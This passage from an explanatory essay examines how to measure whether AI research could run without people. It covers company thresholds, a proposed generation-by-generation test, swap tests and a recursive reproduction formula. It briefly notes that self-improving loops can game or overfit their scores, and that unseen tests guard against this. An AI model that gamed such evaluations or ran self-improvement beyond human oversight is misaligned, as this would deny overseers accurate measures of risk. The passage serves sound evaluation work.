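Nobody can measure the speed-up in research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, as the wide range around METR's estimate shows. A threshold can prompt a company to prepare, but a company that waits until the estimate is clearly above 2 may act long after the real crossing. The estimate also depends on who has access to unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that adding more of Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

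Asking staff has not worked well either. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR found that a survey of employees gave little evidence about the risk, because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. The summary also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests. It asked Anthropic for indicators that would change before automation was complete.

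OpenAI's highest threshold, called Critical, is fully automated AI research and development. One sign of crossing it would be sustained improvements across model generations in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI's policy is then to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Google DeepMind's threshold is reached when AI can fully automate a Google team that works on improving AI capabilities, at a roughly comparable total cost. These were the companies' rules in mid-September 2026, according to The Rundown AI.

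Anthropic's test for acceleration measures speed, which can rise without closure. The thresholds for replacing staff are closer to measuring closure, but they include cost, so a system that could do all the work at ten times the price might not count. OpenAI's requirement of gains across several generations is the only one of these thresholds that explicitly covers more than a single model, but if the company measured only speed, people could still take part in each generation.

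Outsiders have little information with which to check any of this. Toner and colleagues found that information about automated AI research comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases" by the companies, and that existing benchmarks are not enough to forecast how it will develop.

### A generation-by-generation test

The most direct way to measure closure is to run the loop without people and see whether it continues. A test could work as follows:

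1. The testers choose a system to start from, save a complete copy of its weights, scaffold and training recipe, and state whether the successor must be a newly trained model or may be a new agent with the same weights.
2. They give the system one instruction and a fixed budget of chips, money and calendar time. Nobody helps it after that.
3. The system designs, trains and checks a successor, and declares it finished.
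4. Separate evaluators score the system and its successor on tests that neither has seen, with the same budget for each.
5. The successor receives a fresh budget of the same size and the same instruction, along with whatever recipe its predecessor left it, and builds the next generation.

Testers would keep three records. The first is human involvement, counted in hours and decisions, because a person can save a failing run with a one-minute instruction. For each intervention, testers should note whether the person rescued the work, approved something that would have gone ahead anyway, or only replaced a broken machine. The second is each generation's gain on the unseen tests, and the third is how long each cycle takes.

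If the system stalled in the first cycle, the log would show which step failed. If the first successor scored well but could not build another, the system would have met the first four conditions of closure but not the fifth. A series of equally good successors would demonstrate closure without recursive self-improvement.

The unseen tests guard against luck as well as gaming. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate what happens when a loop makes only useless changes but keeps any that beats its best score so far. If the scores contain independent random noise, after 99 changes the loop will have accepted about four on average, and its best score will have risen by about 2.5 times the typical size of the noise. Its expected gain on a fresh test is zero. Weco's AIDE² accepted seven of its 99 rewrites. That count alone would be weak evidence of progress, but its better grades on separate tasks are much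 more convincing.

The whole series also has to run more than once from the same start, since a single success might be luck. Researchers rarely do this. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. About 60% tested the result on tasks not used to select it, but only 22% independently evaluated two or more reruns of the full loop. An AI assistant did most of the first round of classifying the studies and made a fair number of mistakes. In a random sample that people classified, the shares were lower, at 45% and 14%.

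### Better builders and harder problems

Scores can rise from one generation to the next even when each generation is no better than the last at building its successor. The builder and the recipe it starts from change together, so a large gain may come from a better builder or from a recipe that was easy to improve. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example in which any builder gains 0.1 from one starting recipe and 0.8 from another. If the old builder gets the first recipe and the new builder gets the second, the new one looks far better, though the two are equally good.

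Their solution is a "swap test", which gives an earlier and a later builder the same starting point and the same budget, then compares their successors. In a generational test, the evaluators could try every combination. The numbers here are invented:

| | Gain from the original recipe | Gain from the improved recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Original system as builder | 10 points | 7.5 points |
| Its successor as builder | 12 points | 9 points |

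An ordinary series would show only the original system's gain of 10 and the successor's gain of 9, so the successor would look slightly worse at research. The full table shows that the successor is 20% better at the same work, but the work has become 25% harder.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds a mathematical model around the same two effects. The model defines a "recursive reproduction number", similar to the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic:

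*R* = *χa*/*σ*

- *a* is how much a small gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research.
- *χ* (chi) is the fraction of that potential gain that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the successor.
- *σ* (sigma) is how quickly further progress becomes harder.

A small improvement leads to larger improvements in later cycles if *R* is above 1, but its effect dies away if *R* is below 1. For example, with *a* at 0.5, *χ* at 0.6 and *σ* at 0.4, *R* is 0.75. If the company got better at carrying improvements over to the next model and *χ* rose to 0.9, *R* would be about 1.13, even though the AI's research ability had not changed. In the invented table, the successor's 20% advantage does not make up for the 25% increase in difficulty, so *R* is below 1.

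Burtsev calls *χ* "operational closure", but it has little to do with full closure. A company can have a high *χ* with many people involved if they evaluate and adopt the AI's work efficiently, while a fully autonomous system can have a low *χ* if most of its work fails its tests. The formula doesn't include the hours and decisions in the human record, so a test of closure has to measure them separately.

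In the model, cycle time is the delay before an improvement leads to better research. The effect of a small improvement can grow by at most a factor of *R* per cycle, no matter how fast the research goes. If *R* is 1.5, the effect can grow by a factor of up to 2.25 in a year with two cycles, or about 5 in a year with four. A company that shortened its cycles would therefore accelerate faster even if *R* stayed the same.

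Burtsev also shows why the speed of progress alone is a poor guide to whether *R* is above 1. More chips or staff can speed up a process whose *R* is below 1, and a process whose *R* has just passed 1 may look like ordinary progress for some time. *R* can also fall again as the easy discoveries run out. These results come from a model with illustrative values, and the quantities still need to be measured at real companies.

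A test of one isolated system could miss the effect of companies learning from each other. Suppose two companies each have an *R* of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Together they have an *R* of 1.1, so their improvements amplify one another, which neither company could achieve alone.

### Small trials so far

No company has reported running the full generational test on a frontier model, but researchers have tried parts of it on smaller systems. Weco's "ignition test" of AIDE² was a swap test, and Schröder's experiment with Lua programs made a similar comparison, but neither found a clear advantage for the improved builder. Dalek tested inheritance over three generations, but only for the program around a language model that stayed the same.

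The Darwin Gödel Machine was compared with a run whose builder never changed. According to Chen, Zhu and Zheng, this shows that letting the builder change helped over a whole run, but it does not isolate how good the later builders were, because the two runs were soon improving different agents. Of 26 studies that claimed to have produced a better improvement procedure, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four compared an earlier and a later procedure from identical starting points with matched budgets.

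Cost is one reason for the gap, and it is harder to avoid than in most AI experiments. A model like the one Karpathy's agent improved is cheap to train but far too weak to run the research project needed to build the next generation. Each successor has to be a capable agent, which sets a minimum cost for every generation. A cheaper trial could start with an open-weight model that already works as an agent and have it post-train a copy of itself, which would then take over its role. That would test the handover, the human record and the swap comparison over several generations without pretraining, the most expensive stage.
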